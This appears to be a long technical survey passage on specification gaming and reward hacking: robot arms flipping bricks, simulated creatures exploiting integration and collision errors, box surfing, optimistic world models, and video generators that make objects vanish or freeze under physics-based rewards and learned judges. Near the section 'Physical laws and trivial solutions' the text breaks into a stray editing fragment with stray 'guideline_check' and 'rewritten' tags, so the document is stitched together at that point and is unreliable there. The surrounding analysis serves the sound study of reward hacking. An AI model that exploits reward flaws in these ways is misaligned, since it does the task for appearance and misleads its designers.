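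*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) identifies the point whose height was rewarded as the brick's bottom face. When the brick is upside down, that face is on top and can pass the height test with nothing holding the brick. The article describes the reward as based on the face's height, but according to a correction in a reply to a reader under the LessWrong copy, the arm received a fixed reward once the face was above 3 cm. If the reward had grown with height, lifting the brick would have earned more than flipping it. With a fixed reward, flipping earned as much as a real grasp and was easier to learn.

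Popov and colleagues found two more failures while designing this reward. In one, the arm learned to grip the brick in a way that prevented stacking. In the other, it kept holding the brick because letting go ended the grasping reward before the stacking reward began. Suppose that holding earns 0.25 per time step, a finished stack earns 1.00 per step and a fumbled brick earns nothing. Holding on then gives more reward on average as long as fewer than one release in four succeeds. After these repairs, and with some training episodes starting part-way through the task, the arm stacked the bricks in 95.5% of 1,000 trials from random starting positions.

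### The camera's viewpoint

A score can also be wrong because of the observer's viewpoint. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes work with DeepMind that trained simulated robots without a hand-written reward. A person repeatedly chose the better of two short clips of a robot, a network learned a reward that fit these choices, and the robot trained on that reward. About 900 choices were enough to teach a backflip. But one robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead placed its gripper between the camera and the object, so it only appeared to be grasping it.

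A camera with focal length $f$ shows a point at sideways offset $X$ and depth $Z$ at the image position $fX/Z$. A ball 20 cm to the side at a depth of 2 metres and a gripper 10 cm to the side at 1 metre both have $X/Z = 0.1$, so they appear at the same place in the image. In that view, only clues such as size and shadow distinguish a gripper that holds the ball from one that hovers a metre in front of it. The evaluators approved clips in which the gripper only appeared to hold the ball, the reward network learned to score such clips highly, and training reinforced the behaviour.

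OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the evaluators judge depth. A more accurate reward network would not have helped, because it would have reproduced the evaluators' mistake more exactly. A neural network that scores robots from a single camera can misjudge depth in the same way.

### Errors in the physics engine

A physics engine moves a simulated world forward in small jumps of time. Many exploits come from what it misses between jumps.

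Sims's engine at first used Euler's method, which treats speed and force as constant throughout each jump. When he scored creatures for swimming, some reached impossible speeds by twitching small body parts very fast. Consider a part that swings back and forth with angular frequency $\omega$, at position $x$ and speed $v$. After a time step $h$, Euler's method gives $x' = x + hv$ and $v' = v - h\omega^2 x$. The part's energy is proportional to $v^2 + \omega^2x^2$, and substituting the new values gives

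$$v'^2 + \omega^2x'^2 = (1 + h^2\omega^2)\,(v^2 + \omega^2x^2).$$

In this simulation, a frictionless swing gains a fraction $h^2\omega^2$ of its energy at every step, where $h$ is the time step and $\omega$ is the angular frequency, when its energy should stay constant. With a step of one millisecond, a part that swings once a second gains about 4% in a second, which may escape notice. A part that swings ten times a second multiplies its energy about fiftyfold in that time. Sims's creatures had driven joints and moved through simulated water, so these figures only illustrate why the creatures benefited from fast twitching but not from slow strokes.

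Collisions are a second source of free energy. Suppose a 1 kg body is 1 mm above the ground and falling at 1 metre per second, and the engine treats the ground as a stiff spring of 30,000 newtons per metre and uses steps of 10 milliseconds. Ignoring gravity, the body travels 10 mm during the next step, so it is 9 mm underground and has not slowed down when the engine checks for contact. A real spring of that stiffness would have stopped it before it was 6 mm deep. The engine then applies the force for a depth of 9 mm, which is 270 newtons, for a full step. This changes the body's velocity by 2.7 metres per second, from 1 downwards to 1.7 upwards, so it leaves the ground faster than it arrived.

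The body arrives with 0.5 joules of kinetic energy and leaves with about 1.4. It gains energy because the engine first detects the contact when the body is already 9 mm inside the spring, a position that stores 1.2 joules that nothing supplied. With 1-millisecond steps, the engine detects the contact almost at once, and the body leaves within half a percent of its arrival speed.

Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots that moved by exploiting a flaw in the physics engine. The robots' bottom cells sank into the ground between time steps and the engine pushed them out, which made the robots vibrate and drift swiftly. Lehman and colleagues explain that, to save computation, the simulator used short time steps for bodies with many cells, which it treated as less stable, and longer ones for bodies with few. Selection therefore favoured bodies of only a few cells, for which the simulation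 was least accurate. Cheney's team responded by increasing the damping at ground contact, raising the minimum body size and changing the rule for the time step.

The table lists further cases. Krakovna and colleagues describe the walking robot, and the others come from Lehman and colleagues.

| Goal | What scored well | Flaw in the software |
|---|---|---|
| Jump (Sims) | Touching two corners of the body together, which threw the creature into the air | An error in the handling of collisions between a creature's own parts |
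| Brake a landing aircraft gently (Feldt, 1997) | Enormous braking force | Numbers too large for memory rolled over to zero, so the calculated stress was zero |
| Get past a wall (the video game NERO) | A wiggle that carried robots up the vertical wall | A little-known bug in the game engine |
| Find a low-energy arrangement of carbon atoms (Punch) | All the atoms at a single point | An energy model that did not exclude overlapping atoms |
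| Walk (Code Bullet, 2019) | Hooking the legs together and sliding | A bug in the simulator |

Feldt had expected the problem to take many generations, so he became suspicious when nearly perfect braking appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. He found no bug in the evolutionary algorithm, so he looked at the simulator. Punch's collaborators, who were physicists, saw immediately that his atoms broke the laws of physics. They patched their energy model, but the next run broke a different law, and they ended the collaboration.

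In OpenAI's 2019 hide-and-seek experiment, agents found new exploits after the researchers had blocked one. Two teams trained against each other in MuJoCo, a widely used physics engine, among movable boxes and ramps. Hiders earned reward for staying out of the seekers' sight, and seekers for finding them. In rare cases, according to the technology news site Packt Hub, hiders ran away endlessly with a box, which worked until the researchers penalised leaving the play area. The agents then learned to build forts and use other strategies the researchers had hoped for. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes how they later found more errors in the physics. Some hiders used flaws in the contact physics to remove ramps from the play area, and some seekers launched themselves into the air by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle.

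The best-known exploit is box surfing, in which a seeker climbs onto a box, grabs it and rides it to the hiders' fort. The agents move by applying a force directly to themselves, and the engine allows this even when they are not touching the ground. A person standing on a box cannot propel it this way, because whatever moves the person forward pushes the box back. The simulator has no opposite push, so agent and box accelerate together. Quanta Magazine reported that the researchers had predicted chasing, hiding and forts but not box surfing. In *Emergent tool use*, OpenAI wrote that it had not known the environment supported some of the strategies it observed. The reward worked as intended, since a surfing seeker did find the hiders.

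### Why the cases give no rate

These case reports don't establish how often exploitation happens. Lehman and colleagues describe their selection as "greatest hits", and nobody counted the experiments in which nothing odd occurred. Krakovna and colleagues had collected about 60 examples by April 2020, also without a total number of experiments for comparison. Such collections also undercount exploitation, missing many cases because researchers have mostly treated these results as a nuisance, fixed the bug and published nothing.

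The collections also favour exploits that a person can see, such as a falling tower or a robot on a wall. A walking policy that gained 5% of its speed from an integration error would look normal, so nobody would report it. The cases support the narrower conclusion that ordinary search, without being given information about the software's flaws, repeatedly found them in different engines and under different scores, often to the designers' surprise.

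### Policies trained inside world models

Robot developers increasingly replace the hand-written physics engine with a world model learned from video. Hou and colleagues describe how developers first used these models to check or rank a policy's proposed actions, and now also train policies inside them. A world model has no collision routine that an engineer could patch. Its errors depend on its training data, and robot datasets consist mostly of successful demonstrations.

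*MIRABENCH* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tests for the error that such data should produce. It defines this error, optimism bias, as the probability that a world model shows a task succeeding when the given actions would make it fail in reality. The paper attributes the bias to the model multiplying two influences, a guess from the opening image about how such scenes usually continue and a weaker correction for the particular actions. Suppose a robot is moving an apple to a crate, but its grip is too weak to hold the apple. If the opening image favours success by 99 to 1, because nearly every training clip ended well, and the weak grip favours failure by 20 to 1, the combined odds still favour success by about 5 to 1. The model would then show the apple reaching the crate about 83% of the time.

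MiraBench takes recorded actions that succeed and alters them in six ways while keeping the opening scene the same:

- halving the commands to the hand, so that the grip is weak
- nearly removing those commands while the robot carries the object
- opening the hand too early
- shaking the arms during contact
- tilting the wrists by 0.8 radians, or about 46 degrees
- enlarging the arm's movement by 30%, so that the hand overshoots

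Some of the world models take written instructions instead of joint commands, so Yang and colleagues described the failure to them in words, for example as an attempt to lift an apple with a grip of 0.1 newtons. A vision-language model then judged seven frames from late in each generated video, and a majority vote decided the outcome. To check their automatic judges, the researchers collected 16,704 human judgements on 906 videos and reported agreement above 85% on a held-out set.

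In nine of the 12 configurations tested, the generated video showed a failure for fewer than half of the sabotaged actions. The table lists seven of the configurations. Its third column is the share of normal tasks that the video completed, and its last column is the share of sabotaged actions for which the video showed a failure.

| World model | Input | Normal task completed | Failure preserved |
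|---|---|---|---|
| DreamDojo 2B | joint commands | 14.0% | 48.7% |
| DreamDojo-GR1 2B | joint commands | 92.0% | 23.1% |
| DreamDojo 14B | joint commands | 18.0% | 12.8% |
| DreamDojo-GR1 14B | joint commands | 92.0% | 12.8% |
| Wan 2.1 14B | text | 58.0% | 87.2% |
| Happy Horse | text | 96.0% | 56.4% |
| Kling 3.0 Omni | text | 100.0% | 35.9% |

The GR1 versions of DreamDojo had extra training on data from a humanoid robot, nearly all of it from successful attempts. This raised the smaller model's normal task completion from 14% to 92%, but the model then preserved less than half as many failures. The larger model preserved few failures before the extra training and no more afterwards. Almost every score in the last column is a multiple of 1/39, which suggests about 39 test cases per model. The smaller model would then have gone from preserving 19 failures to 9. That drop is probably more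 than chance, but it is only one comparison.

Wan 2.1's high score may partly reflect poor video generation. In a pilot study, human annotators found only 6.9% of its videos of sabotaged actions physically plausible, and Yang and colleagues warn that a model that rarely generates a recognisable success will rarely generate a false one. (The pilot's bias figures are unreliable, since the table gives 35.7% for Happy Horse and the text gives 62.1%.) The benchmark also assumes that every altered action fails, but a hand given half its usual command might still hold a light apple, and a model that predicted success would then be right. The comparison between text and joint-angle inputs is uneven too, because a sentence stating that the robot drops the apple is easier to interpret than a changed list of joint angles.

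Yang and colleagues did not train any policy, so their results show that exploitation is possible, not that it occurred. In an invented example of how it could occur, a careful grasp succeeds 90% of the time in reality and a hasty one 30%, but an optimistic world model predicts 95% and 85%. If success earns 1 point and the hasty grasp also earns a speed bonus of 0.15, the careful grasp scores higher in reality, by 0.90 to 0.45, but the hasty grasp scores higher in the world model, by 1.00 to 0.95. Training in the world model would therefore teach the robot a grasp that usually drops the object in reality, even if success is judged perfectly and the speed bonus is reasonable. The theorem on exploitable world models describes this reversal of ranking.

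An overly optimistic world model can also prevent learning. If it shows every attempt in a GRPO group succeeding, all the scores are equal and the policy does not change, even if some of those attempts would have failed on a robot.

### Randomised simulators and trials on hardware

A common defence in hand-written engines is domain randomisation. Developers vary simulator settings such as friction, mass or delay between training episodes, so the policy has to do well on average. This makes an exploit that depends on one setting much less useful. For example, an exploit that scores 20 points in a tenth of episodes and nothing in the rest averages 2, which is less than a gait that scores 5 in every episode. A large enough exploit still beats the gait, since one that scores 100 points in the same tenth of episodes averages 10.

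Randomisation helps only where the flaw depends on something the developers vary. The collision described above would stop producing free energy in episodes with a short time step, but box surfing would work at any friction and any mass, because the flaw lies in the rule for how agents move. Randomisation also doesn't fix a bad measurement. The flipped brick would have passed the height test in every version of the simulator. World models have no friction setting to vary. Developers could train several of them and average the results, but models that had all learned from successful demonstrations would probably all overestimate how often actions succeed. Yang and colleagues suggest adding failures to the training data and training models to distinguish actions that work from similar ones that do not.

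Testing a policy on a real robot is a good way to detect exploited engine errors, because hardware can't gain energy from a rounding mistake. But a policy that exploits nothing can also fail on the robot, because simulators are always somewhat inaccurate and a real table may be more slippery than the simulated one. Yang and colleagues cite earlier work on learned simulators showing that policies trained in a poor simulator fail to transfer. To separate the two explanations, researchers need success rates in the simulator and on the robot, both before and after training. If success rises from 40% to 90% in the simulator and from 35% to 75% on the robot, the simulator overstates the success rate but is still useful for training. If the same simulator gain comes with a drop from 35% to 30% on the robot, the policy improved only in the simulator, and the next step is to watch what it does there.

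Hardware trials are much less effective at exposing measurement errors. A real arm can flip a brick, and a sensor that reports the height of the brick's bottom face will record a grasp. A real gripper can hover in front of a camera and appear to be holding an object. Krakovna and colleagues regard simulator bugs as one example of a designer's false assumption, and designers can also make false assumptions outside the simulator. A hardware trial exposes these errors only if someone judges success by a different method from the one that produced the reward, such as counting the finished stacks.

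## Video generators trained on equations of motion

The exploits in physics engines depended on a bug or a badly chosen measurement. A reward written as an equation of motion can fail without either, because many videos besides the intended one satisfy the equation.

For their method, NewtonRewards, Le and colleagues fine-tuned Open-Sora v1.2, an openly available video generator, on 50,000 simulated clips of five kinds of motion: free fall, horizontal throws, parabolic throws, sliding down a ramp with friction, and sliding up one. Each clip has 32 frames at 16 frames per second, and the generator receives a text prompt and the first four frames. Acceleration is constant in all five motions, so one formula describes them all.

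The reward stage then combines two penalties. The Newtonian term is the constant-acceleration penalty $\lVert\phi_{t+1} - 2\phi_t + \phi_{t-1}\rVert_2^2$, where the optical flow $\phi$ comes from the RAFT network. For the "mass" term, the video network V-JEPA 2 turns each frame into features, a list of numbers that describe its content. The penalty is the squared distance between these features and those of a simulated video of the same scene.

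### Which videos satisfy the formula

The table applies the Newtonian penalty to three successive flow values, in pixels per frame, with downward motion counted as positive.

| Motion | Flow | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal fall | 2, 4, 6 | 0 |
| Real fall, measured with a small error | 2, 4.5, 6 | 1 |
| Steady floating | 3, 3, 3 | 0 |
| Falling upwards | −2, −4, −6 | 0 |
| Still or absent object | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

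The real fall gives 6 − 2 × 4.5 + 2 = −1, which squares to 1. An empty scene therefore scores better than a real fall with half a pixel of measurement error. Objects that float or fall upward score perfectly because the formula requires constant acceleration but does not include the strength of gravity, $g$, or otherwise set the acceleration's size or direction.

The formula also favours slow motion. If every flow value shrinks by a factor $\lambda$, the penalty shrinks by $\lambda^2$. At half speed, the imperfect fall has flows of 1, 2.25 and 3 and a penalty of 0.25, and at a tenth of the speed the penalty is 0.01. Slowing any imperfect motion therefore lowers the penalty, so back-propagation can gradually push the generator towards producing motionless video.

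Even perfect motion may be penalized, because the penalty covers the whole frame and, as written, subtracts flow values at fixed pixels. Suppose an object moves at a steady 4 pixels per frame and covers a certain pixel for two frames. The flow at that pixel over six frames is 0, 0, 4, 4, 0, 0. Its second differences are 4, −4, −4 and 4, so the squared penalties add up to 64, although the object never accelerated. At 2 pixels per frame, the total is 16. If the object vanishes, the flow at the pixels it covered drops to zero, as it would if the object had moved on, and the object crosses no further pixels. Under this reading, only a scene where nothing moves is sure to have zero penalty.

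### An ablation that hardly shows the failure

In an ablation, Le and colleagues removed each of their two terms in turn and trained again. The table gives the improvement over the fine-tuned generator on five measures, each comparing the generated object with the one in the simulated clip.

| Measure | Both terms | Without mass term | Without Newtonian term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position error | 12.39% | 3.92% | −1.00% |
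| Distance between object regions | 7.25% | 5.26% | −1.27% |
| Overlap of object regions | 14.78% | 5.62% | 3.81% |
| Velocity error | 5.87% | 1.97% | −0.04% |
| Acceleration error | 8.46% | 23.75% | −0.23% |
| Average | 9.75% | 8.10% | 0.25% |

Without the mass term, the generator learned to make objects vanish, yet every measure improved. Acceleration error improved almost three times as much as with the full method, which masked most of the drop in average improvement. The average across all measures was only 1.65 percentage points lower than with the full method. Excluding acceleration error, the average improvement was 10.1% with both terms and 4.2% without the mass term.

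The way the benchmark calculates acceleration helps explain this. It divides the second difference of the object's position by the square of the time between frames, which at 16 frames per second multiplies any jitter by 256. A one-pixel error in a single frame of a 512-pixel image becomes an acceleration error of one image height per second squared. Suppose the correct acceleration is 2 in these units, and a generator gets the fall right on average but adds jitter to the acceleration with a typical size of 3. Its error is 3, while a motionless object has an error of only 2, so the benchmark would rank the motionless object higher.

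A vanished object has no position to compare, and the definitions of the measures include no rule for frames in which the segmentation network, which outlines the object, finds nothing. If the evaluation skips these frames, a disappearance does not affect the position, velocity or acceleration error. It would lower the overlap, but not by much, because the generated and simulated objects shared on average only 11% of their combined area before reward training.

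Le and colleagues do not report how often objects vanish. They show example clips, and their quantitative evidence is the average speed, which fell by 67% without the mass term. That drop could occur if two thirds of the objects vanished and the rest moved normally, or if every object slowed to a third of its speed. The paper describes the run as driving all velocities to zero, but a third of the average speed remained. The evaluation already runs a segmentation network on every clip, so counting the frames where it finds no object would show how often objects vanish.

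With both terms, average speed still fell by 30%. The paper gives no average speed for the simulated clips, so the drop could have corrected motion that was too fast, or it could be a milder form of the same collapse. Velocity error improved, which suggests a correction.

Without the mass term, the vertical residual fell by 71% but the horizontal one rose by 94%, and their sum fell by about 20%. With the mass term, the sum fell by 57%, so the generator trained on both Newton's formula and the mass term obeys the formula better than the one trained on the formula alone. Compared with the starting generator, the run without the mass term is reward hacking, since the overall residual improved while objects disappeared. But it does not meet the strict definition in *Reward as an Agent*, which requires a hacking policy to outscore one that does what the designers intended. Making objects vanish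 was an easy way to reduce the penalty, and training led to it although a better solution existed.

### What the mass term does

The mass term helps because it penalizes generated videos in which the object vanishes. The object is visible throughout the simulated video, so if it vanishes from the generated one, the features no longer match and the penalty rises in every later frame. The term doesn't measure mass, since a hollow ball and a solid one that look alike have the same features, and mass makes no difference in free fall anyway.

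In the ablation, training on the mass term alone made the position error slightly worse, so the term probably contributes little information about the motion. This is evidence against the idea that the gains come from the simulated video showing the generator where the object should be. The mass term seems to keep the object in the picture while the Newtonian term smooths its path.

Le and colleagues present their method as a set of rules that a program can verify without human or learned judgement. The Newtonian formula needs only the generated video, but it has a trivial solution. The mass term that guards against this solution needs a simulated video of every training scene, so in practice the method relies on examples of the right answer.

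The full method also improved the generator by an average of 8.6% on 5,000 clips with greater heights, higher speeds and different slopes than in training. This test did not include the version without the mass term, so it does not show whether vanishing becomes more or less common in unfamiliar scenes.

### Physical laws and trivial solutions

" text's source title if present, and there is none.
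</guideline_check>

<rewritten>
The problem is older than video generators. Stewart and Ermon (2016), in *Label-Free Supervision of Neural Networks with Physics and Domain Knowledge*, trained small networks to locate objects in real videos without giving them the correct positions. For a thrown pillow, they required the network's height estimates to lie on a parabola with the curvature that gravity produces. With this constraint alone, the network's estimates on new images had a correlation of 90.1% with hand-marked heights.

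For a man walking across the frame, Stewart and Ermon required the position estimates to change at a constant rate. A network that gives the same position for every frame satisfies this rule, and training always ended there unless they prevented it. They added a reward for estimates that varied over the sequence. The network could increase this reward without limit by giving larger and larger numbers, so they also penalised estimates outside the range 0 to 10. With both additions, the correlation reached 95.4%.

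The two cases differ because only the rule for gravity contains the number $g$. Halving a set of correct heights also halves their curvature, which then no longer matches gravity, so the rule is broken. Positions that change at a constant rate still do so when multiplied by one half, or even by zero, so scaling them does not break the rule for the walking man. The formula of Le and colleagues has the same weakness, as do many other laws when a designer writes them as a quantity that must equal zero. For example, objects that never move conserve momentum, and objects that never touch cannot pass through each other.

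Writing $g$ into a video reward is harder than it sounds. Li, Michel and colleagues (2025), in *PISA Experiments*, give the image height of a falling object as

$$y(t) = \frac{f}{Z}\left(Y_0 - \tfrac{1}{2}gt^2\right),$$

where $f$ is the camera's focal length, $Z$ the object's distance and $Y_0$ its starting height. The acceleration in the image is therefore $fg/Z$, so an object 1 metre away accelerates three times as fast on screen as one 3 metres away. On a ramp, the angle and the friction matter too. A simulator records all these values, but a designer who uses them must supply the correct acceleration for every clip, and the reward is then no longer a general formula.

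Even if the acceleration is known, a reward based on it would not stop a generator from making objects vanish. The background is supposed to stay still, so the rule can apply only to the object's pixels, and if there is no object there is nothing to check. This problem does not arise for Stewart and Ermon's networks, which take a video of a pillow as input and cannot remove the pillow from it. A generator's reward would need a separate test that the object is still there.

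Rewards based on more elaborate physics can also favour stillness. *PhyMotion* (2026) describes a reward for videos of people. It reconstructs a 3D body from the video, transfers the motion to a humanoid in the MuJoCo physics engine, and scores joint movement, ground contact and the forces the motion would require. It penalises fast-turning joints, sliding feet, large torques and effort (torque multiplied by joint speed). A person standing still has motionless joints, planted feet and zero effort by this measure, and so should score well on nearly everything.

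*PhyMotion* recommends watching the three scores separately during training, because one score rising at the expense of the others would be an early sign of reward hacking. That check would probably miss a generator that makes people stop moving, since stillness could raise all three scores at once. There is no sign that this happened on a large scale. Training included a KL penalty, and in blind comparisons raters preferred the trained generator's videos by 68 Elo points. The raters judged body structure, balance, naturalness and overall preference, so the comparisons did not directly test how much the people in the videos moved.

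Learned judges can suppress motion too. *Video Generation Models* (2026), a survey of training methods, suggests adding physics-based rewards to complement them. The Newtonian residual would be a poor choice here because it also favours less motion. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models via Velocity Matching* (2026) instead rewards optical flow directly.

### Comparing the video with a reference

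Comparing the output with a reference video keeps a motionless object from scoring best. If the correct flow is 2, 4, 6 and the reward is minus the total difference from it, an imperfect fall of 2, 4.5, 6 scores −0.5, floating at 3, 3, 3 scores −5, and a motionless object scores −12, so the reward now ranks them correctly.

Li, Michel and colleagues based the PISA rewards on comparisons between generated videos and simulated clips. They fine-tuned Open-Sora v1.2 on 5,000 simulated clips of objects dropping to the ground or onto other objects, then trained separate versions with the flow, depth and segmentation rewards. The flow and depth rewards are minus the difference in flow or depth between the generated video and the simulated clip. The segmentation reward is the overlap between the object's outlines in the two, measured as the shared area divided by the combined area.

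The table shows results on 361 filmed drops and on 30 simulated clips with objects and backgrounds that were not in the training data. The error is the distance between the generated object's centre and its correct position. Lower errors and higher overlaps are better.

| Reward added after fine-tuning | Error, filmed | Overlap, filmed | Error, simulated | Overlap, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
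| None | 0.076 | 0.139 | 0.028 | 0.129 |
| Segmentation | 0.075 | 0.142 | 0.032 | 0.145 |
| Flow | 0.067 | 0.136 | 0.022 | 0.071 |
| Depth | 0.067 | 0.129 | 0.022 | 0.096 |

On the simulated clips, the flow reward cut the position error by 21% but also cut the overlap by 45%. Li, Michel and colleagues use overlap to measure object permanence, or whether an object continues to exist. They take the table as evidence that a designer can choose a reward to suit the aspect of motion that needs work. The table can also be read as a warning, since two of the three rewards improved the object's path but reduced the overlap. Thirty clips is a small sample, but the overlap also fell on the 30 simulated clips with familiar objects, from 0.165 to 0.122 under the flow reward. The change was slight on the filmed drops.

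The generator may make the object vanish because this can produce less error than drawing it in the wrong place. For example, say the object covers 100 pixels and should move at 4 pixels per frame. If the generator draws it at the right speed but entirely in the wrong place, the flow is off by 4 at the 100 pixels where the object is and at the 100 where it should be, for a total error of 800. If the object vanishes, the flow is wrong only at the 100 pixels where it should be, and the error is 400.

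If the generated object has the same size and speed as the correct one, it must cover at least half of the correct area to score better than no object. This is an overlap of one third on the scale in the table, and the average overlap on the simulated clips was 0.129 before reward training. Overlap varies a lot around this average because the object starts in the correct position and drifts away later, but the flow reward would probably still favor removing the object in many frames. Once the object has landed and come to rest, its correct flow is zero, so its absence does not lower the reward.

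The depth reward also counts a misplaced object twice, but it penalises the object's absence after landing. The segmentation reward gives zero to a missing object or a completely misplaced one and more to any overlap, so making the object vanish never earns more than showing it. Of the three rewards, only this one raised the overlap.

Other evidence is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it. Li, Michel and colleagues note that objects sometimes disappear after a collision in example clips from their reward-trained generator, and they mention blurry objects as a limitation. Blurring or shrinking could also lower the overlap. Le and colleagues trained a generator with PISA's flow reward on their own data and show a clip in which an object on a ramp disappears. In their tests, this reward reduced acceleration error by 18% but slightly increased velocity error, an uneven result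 similar to that of NewtonRewards without the mass term. However, the overlap rose by 7%, contrary to the result in *PISA Experiments*. Neither paper counts the disappearances before and after reward training, so it is unknown how many the reward caused.

A single starting image can also allow more than one correct video. Through a camera half a metre above the ground, an object 1 metre away and 0.7 metres up can look the same as one three times as large that is 3 metres away and 1.1 metres up. The nearer object takes 0.38 seconds to land, and the farther one takes 0.47 seconds. If a generated video correctly shows one fall but is compared with a simulated clip of the other, the difference is counted as a mistake.

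A generator trained on simulated falls may not learn the law behind them. When Li, Michel and colleagues tested starting heights and distances outside the training range, the overlap dropped from 0.155 to 0.049 and the error in landing time doubled.

### Collisions and the shortest way to a good score

*PhysRVG* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) uses filmed and video-game motion as the reference. The generator receives the first five frames, which establish the object's speed as well as its position and so remove much of the ambiguity of a single image. The researchers collected about 700 clips of collisions, pendulums, falling and rolling, and kept about 50 for testing. They marked the position of each relevant object in the first frame by hand, and a segmentation network tracked it through the clip.

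The reward is minus the trajectory offset, which is the average distance in pixels between the generated and the filmed object's centre. For $N$ objects with filmed positions $p^{\text{ref}}$ and generated positions $p^{\text{gen}}$, it is

$$O = \frac{1}{NT}\sum_{s=1}^{N}\sum_{t}\left\lVert p^{\text{ref}}_{t,s} - p^{\text{gen}}_{t,s}\right\rVert_2 ,$$

where $t$ runs over the generated part of a clip of $T$ frames. Freezing does badly under this reward. If a ball should roll 5 pixels per frame for 44 frames, a ball that stays put is off by 113 pixels on average. After training with their full method, the generator had an average offset of 15.

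When Zhang and colleagues used the plain offset as the reward, the generator came to favour simple linear motion and avoid complex collisions. They do not analyse why, but an invented example shows how a distance-based reward can have this effect. Suppose a ball should bounce off a block and end up 30 pixels to one side of its original line. A generator that attempts the bounce but picks the correct side only 40% of the time is off by 60 pixels the rest of the time, for an average error of 36 pixels. A generator that lets the ball roll straight on is always off by 30 pixels, so it scores better even though the collision in its video has no effect.

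The remedy was to give more weight to frames near a collision. A program detects collisions by looking for sudden changes in acceleration. The offset then has a weight of 3 in the collision frame, 2 in the frames just before and after it, and 1 in all others. For a single collision in 44 generated frames, this raises those three frames' share of the total weight from 7% to 15%.

Zhang and colleagues do not say clearly whether the extra weight on certain frames is based on the filmed or the generated trajectory. Their pseudocode runs the collision detector on each generated video. If the weights are based on the generated trajectory, a video without a collision has no heavily weighted frames, so the generator can avoid the extra penalty by leaving the collision out. Basing the weights on the filmed trajectory would prevent this.

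The measured results give little support for the new weights. The offset was 15.41 pixels with equal weights and 15.03 with the chosen ones, an improvement of 2.5%, and the overlap was 0.64 with both. Raising the weight of the collision frame from three to five increased the offset to 16.17 pixels. The 0.38-pixel improvement could easily be chance, since there were only about 50 test clips, only some of them contained collisions, and no repeat runs were reported. The evidence that equal weights lead to bad collisions and that the new weights fix them consists of example clips.

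The failure may still have been real. The test measures the same offset that training minimises, so a generator that has found a way to lower the offset without proper collisions also does well on the test. Training also adds a term that makes the generator imitate the filmed clip directly whenever a group of generated videos has an average offset above 8 pixels. Zhang and colleagues introduced this term because reinforcement learning alone made difficult clips worse while easy ones continued to improve. The runs that compared the weights probably all included the term, which may have hidden the failure by correcting many of the collisions whatever the weights were.

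Separate benchmarks suggest that the complete method improved the motion. On VideoPhy-2, which rates physical plausibility, the trained generator scored 0.44, against 0.21 for Wan2.2 5B, the model it was built from. On VBench's measure of how much moves in a video, the trained generator scored 52 and Wan2.2 5B scored 56, so motion had not collapsed. The comparison is uneven because the trained generator receives five frames of real motion, while the original model receives only one image.

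The remaining errors are ones the offset does not measure. Zhang and colleagues show clips in which objects change colour after a collision, and one in which an extra ball appears when the original ball turns. The reward follows only the centres of the marked objects, so it penalises neither error. PISA's flow reward compares the whole frame and would penalise the extra ball if it moved, but not a change of colour.

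## Video generators trained on learned judges

The equations in the previous section covered only what someone had written into them, so a ball could change colour without losing any reward. A learned judge responds to the whole picture, but nobody can tell from its weights what it rewards, so researchers have to find its gaps by testing it.

### How the judges score a video

Most judges learn from human choices. People compare two clips, and a network learns to give each clip a score $s$ that predicts the choice. The usual rule, called the Bradley–Terry model, is

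$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A - s_B)}},$$

so a lead of one point means that about 73% of viewers should prefer clip A. This training fixes the scores only for clips like those that people compared. For any other clip, the score is an extrapolation.

VideoReward, which many papers call VideoAlign, learned its three scores in roughly this way. PickScore learned from choices between still images, so when a developer applies it to a video frame by frame, the order of the frames doesn't affect the score.

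UnifiedReward-Flex is a vision-language model that writes out its reasoning before it scores a clip. Li, Lin and colleagues describe it as assessing each clip under some fixed headings and some that it generates for that clip. Its developers trained it first on examples of such reasoning and then on preferences.

WMReward uses no human preferences. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-time Physics Alignment of Video Generative Models with Latent World Models*, built it from V-JEPA 2, which learned to predict the features of hidden parts of a video from the visible parts. A window slides along the generated clip. At each position $k$, V-JEPA 2 predicts the features $\hat z_k$ of the next few frames from the frames before them, then encodes the frames that the generator actually drew as $z_k$. The average mismatch is called surprise:

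$$\text{surprise} = \frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{k\in K}\big(1-\cos(\hat z_k, z_k)\big),$$

where $K$ is the set of window positions and the cosine is 1 when the two sets of features point the same way. Lower surprise counts as a higher reward, on the assumption that a good predictor of real videos will be wrong more often about impossible ones.

### Testing judges on slowed video

Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Motion-Aware Reward Modeling for Instruction-Guided Video Editing*, tested judges on edited clips. An edit might change a walker's coat but should not change how the person walks. The researchers made three damaged versions of each of 120 edits, all of the same length. One shows every second frame twice, one shows every fourth frame four times, and one repeats the first frame throughout.

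Several judges scored all four versions. One combined common metrics for text match, similarity to the original footage and consistency between frames. Another, VideoScore, is a network trained on human ratings. The last row of the table shows scores from a judge trained for the study to detect lost motion.

| Judge | A damaged version scored highest | Original scored above the version with doubled frames | Original scored above the frozen version |
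|---|---|---|---|
| Composite of metrics | 97% | 6% | 1% |
| VideoScore | 80% | 58% | 50% |
| VideoReward, overall | 76% | 35% | 43% |
| VideoReward, motion quality only | 98% | 11% | 7% |
| Motion-aware judge | 0% | 100% | 100% |

Three of the four versions are damaged, so random scores would rank a damaged one first 75% of the time. The overall scores from VideoScore and VideoReward did so about as often, which means the damage had little effect on them. The composite and VideoReward's motion-quality score ranked a damaged version first far more often than chance. The average motion-quality score was higher for the frozen clips (−0.13) than for the originals (−0.65).

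In a separate test, however, 25 human raters preferred the original, which won 96% of votes against doubled frames and 98% against the version that holds each frame four times.

The composite fails because identical frames are perfectly consistent, so freezing a clip maximises the consistency part of its score. When Li, Gao and colleagues removed the consistency metrics, a damaged version came first in only 62% of cases.

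The failure of the learned judges is harder to explain. Before teaching their own judge about motion, Li, Gao and colleagues trained a simple classifier on its internal features to separate original clips from damaged ones. The classifier was right 96% of the time for frozen clips but only 53% for clips with doubled frames, barely better than guessing. A score computed from such features can hardly penalise mild slowing. The preference data may also contribute. If fast motion in generated clips usually comes with visible mistakes, a network can learn to penalise motion itself.

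Claude Opus 4.8, a general vision-language model, did little better on mild damage. On a scale of 1 to 7, its average scores were 5.29 for the original edits, 5.38 for the versions with doubled frames and 3.71 for the frozen ones.

### Motion collapse under optimisation

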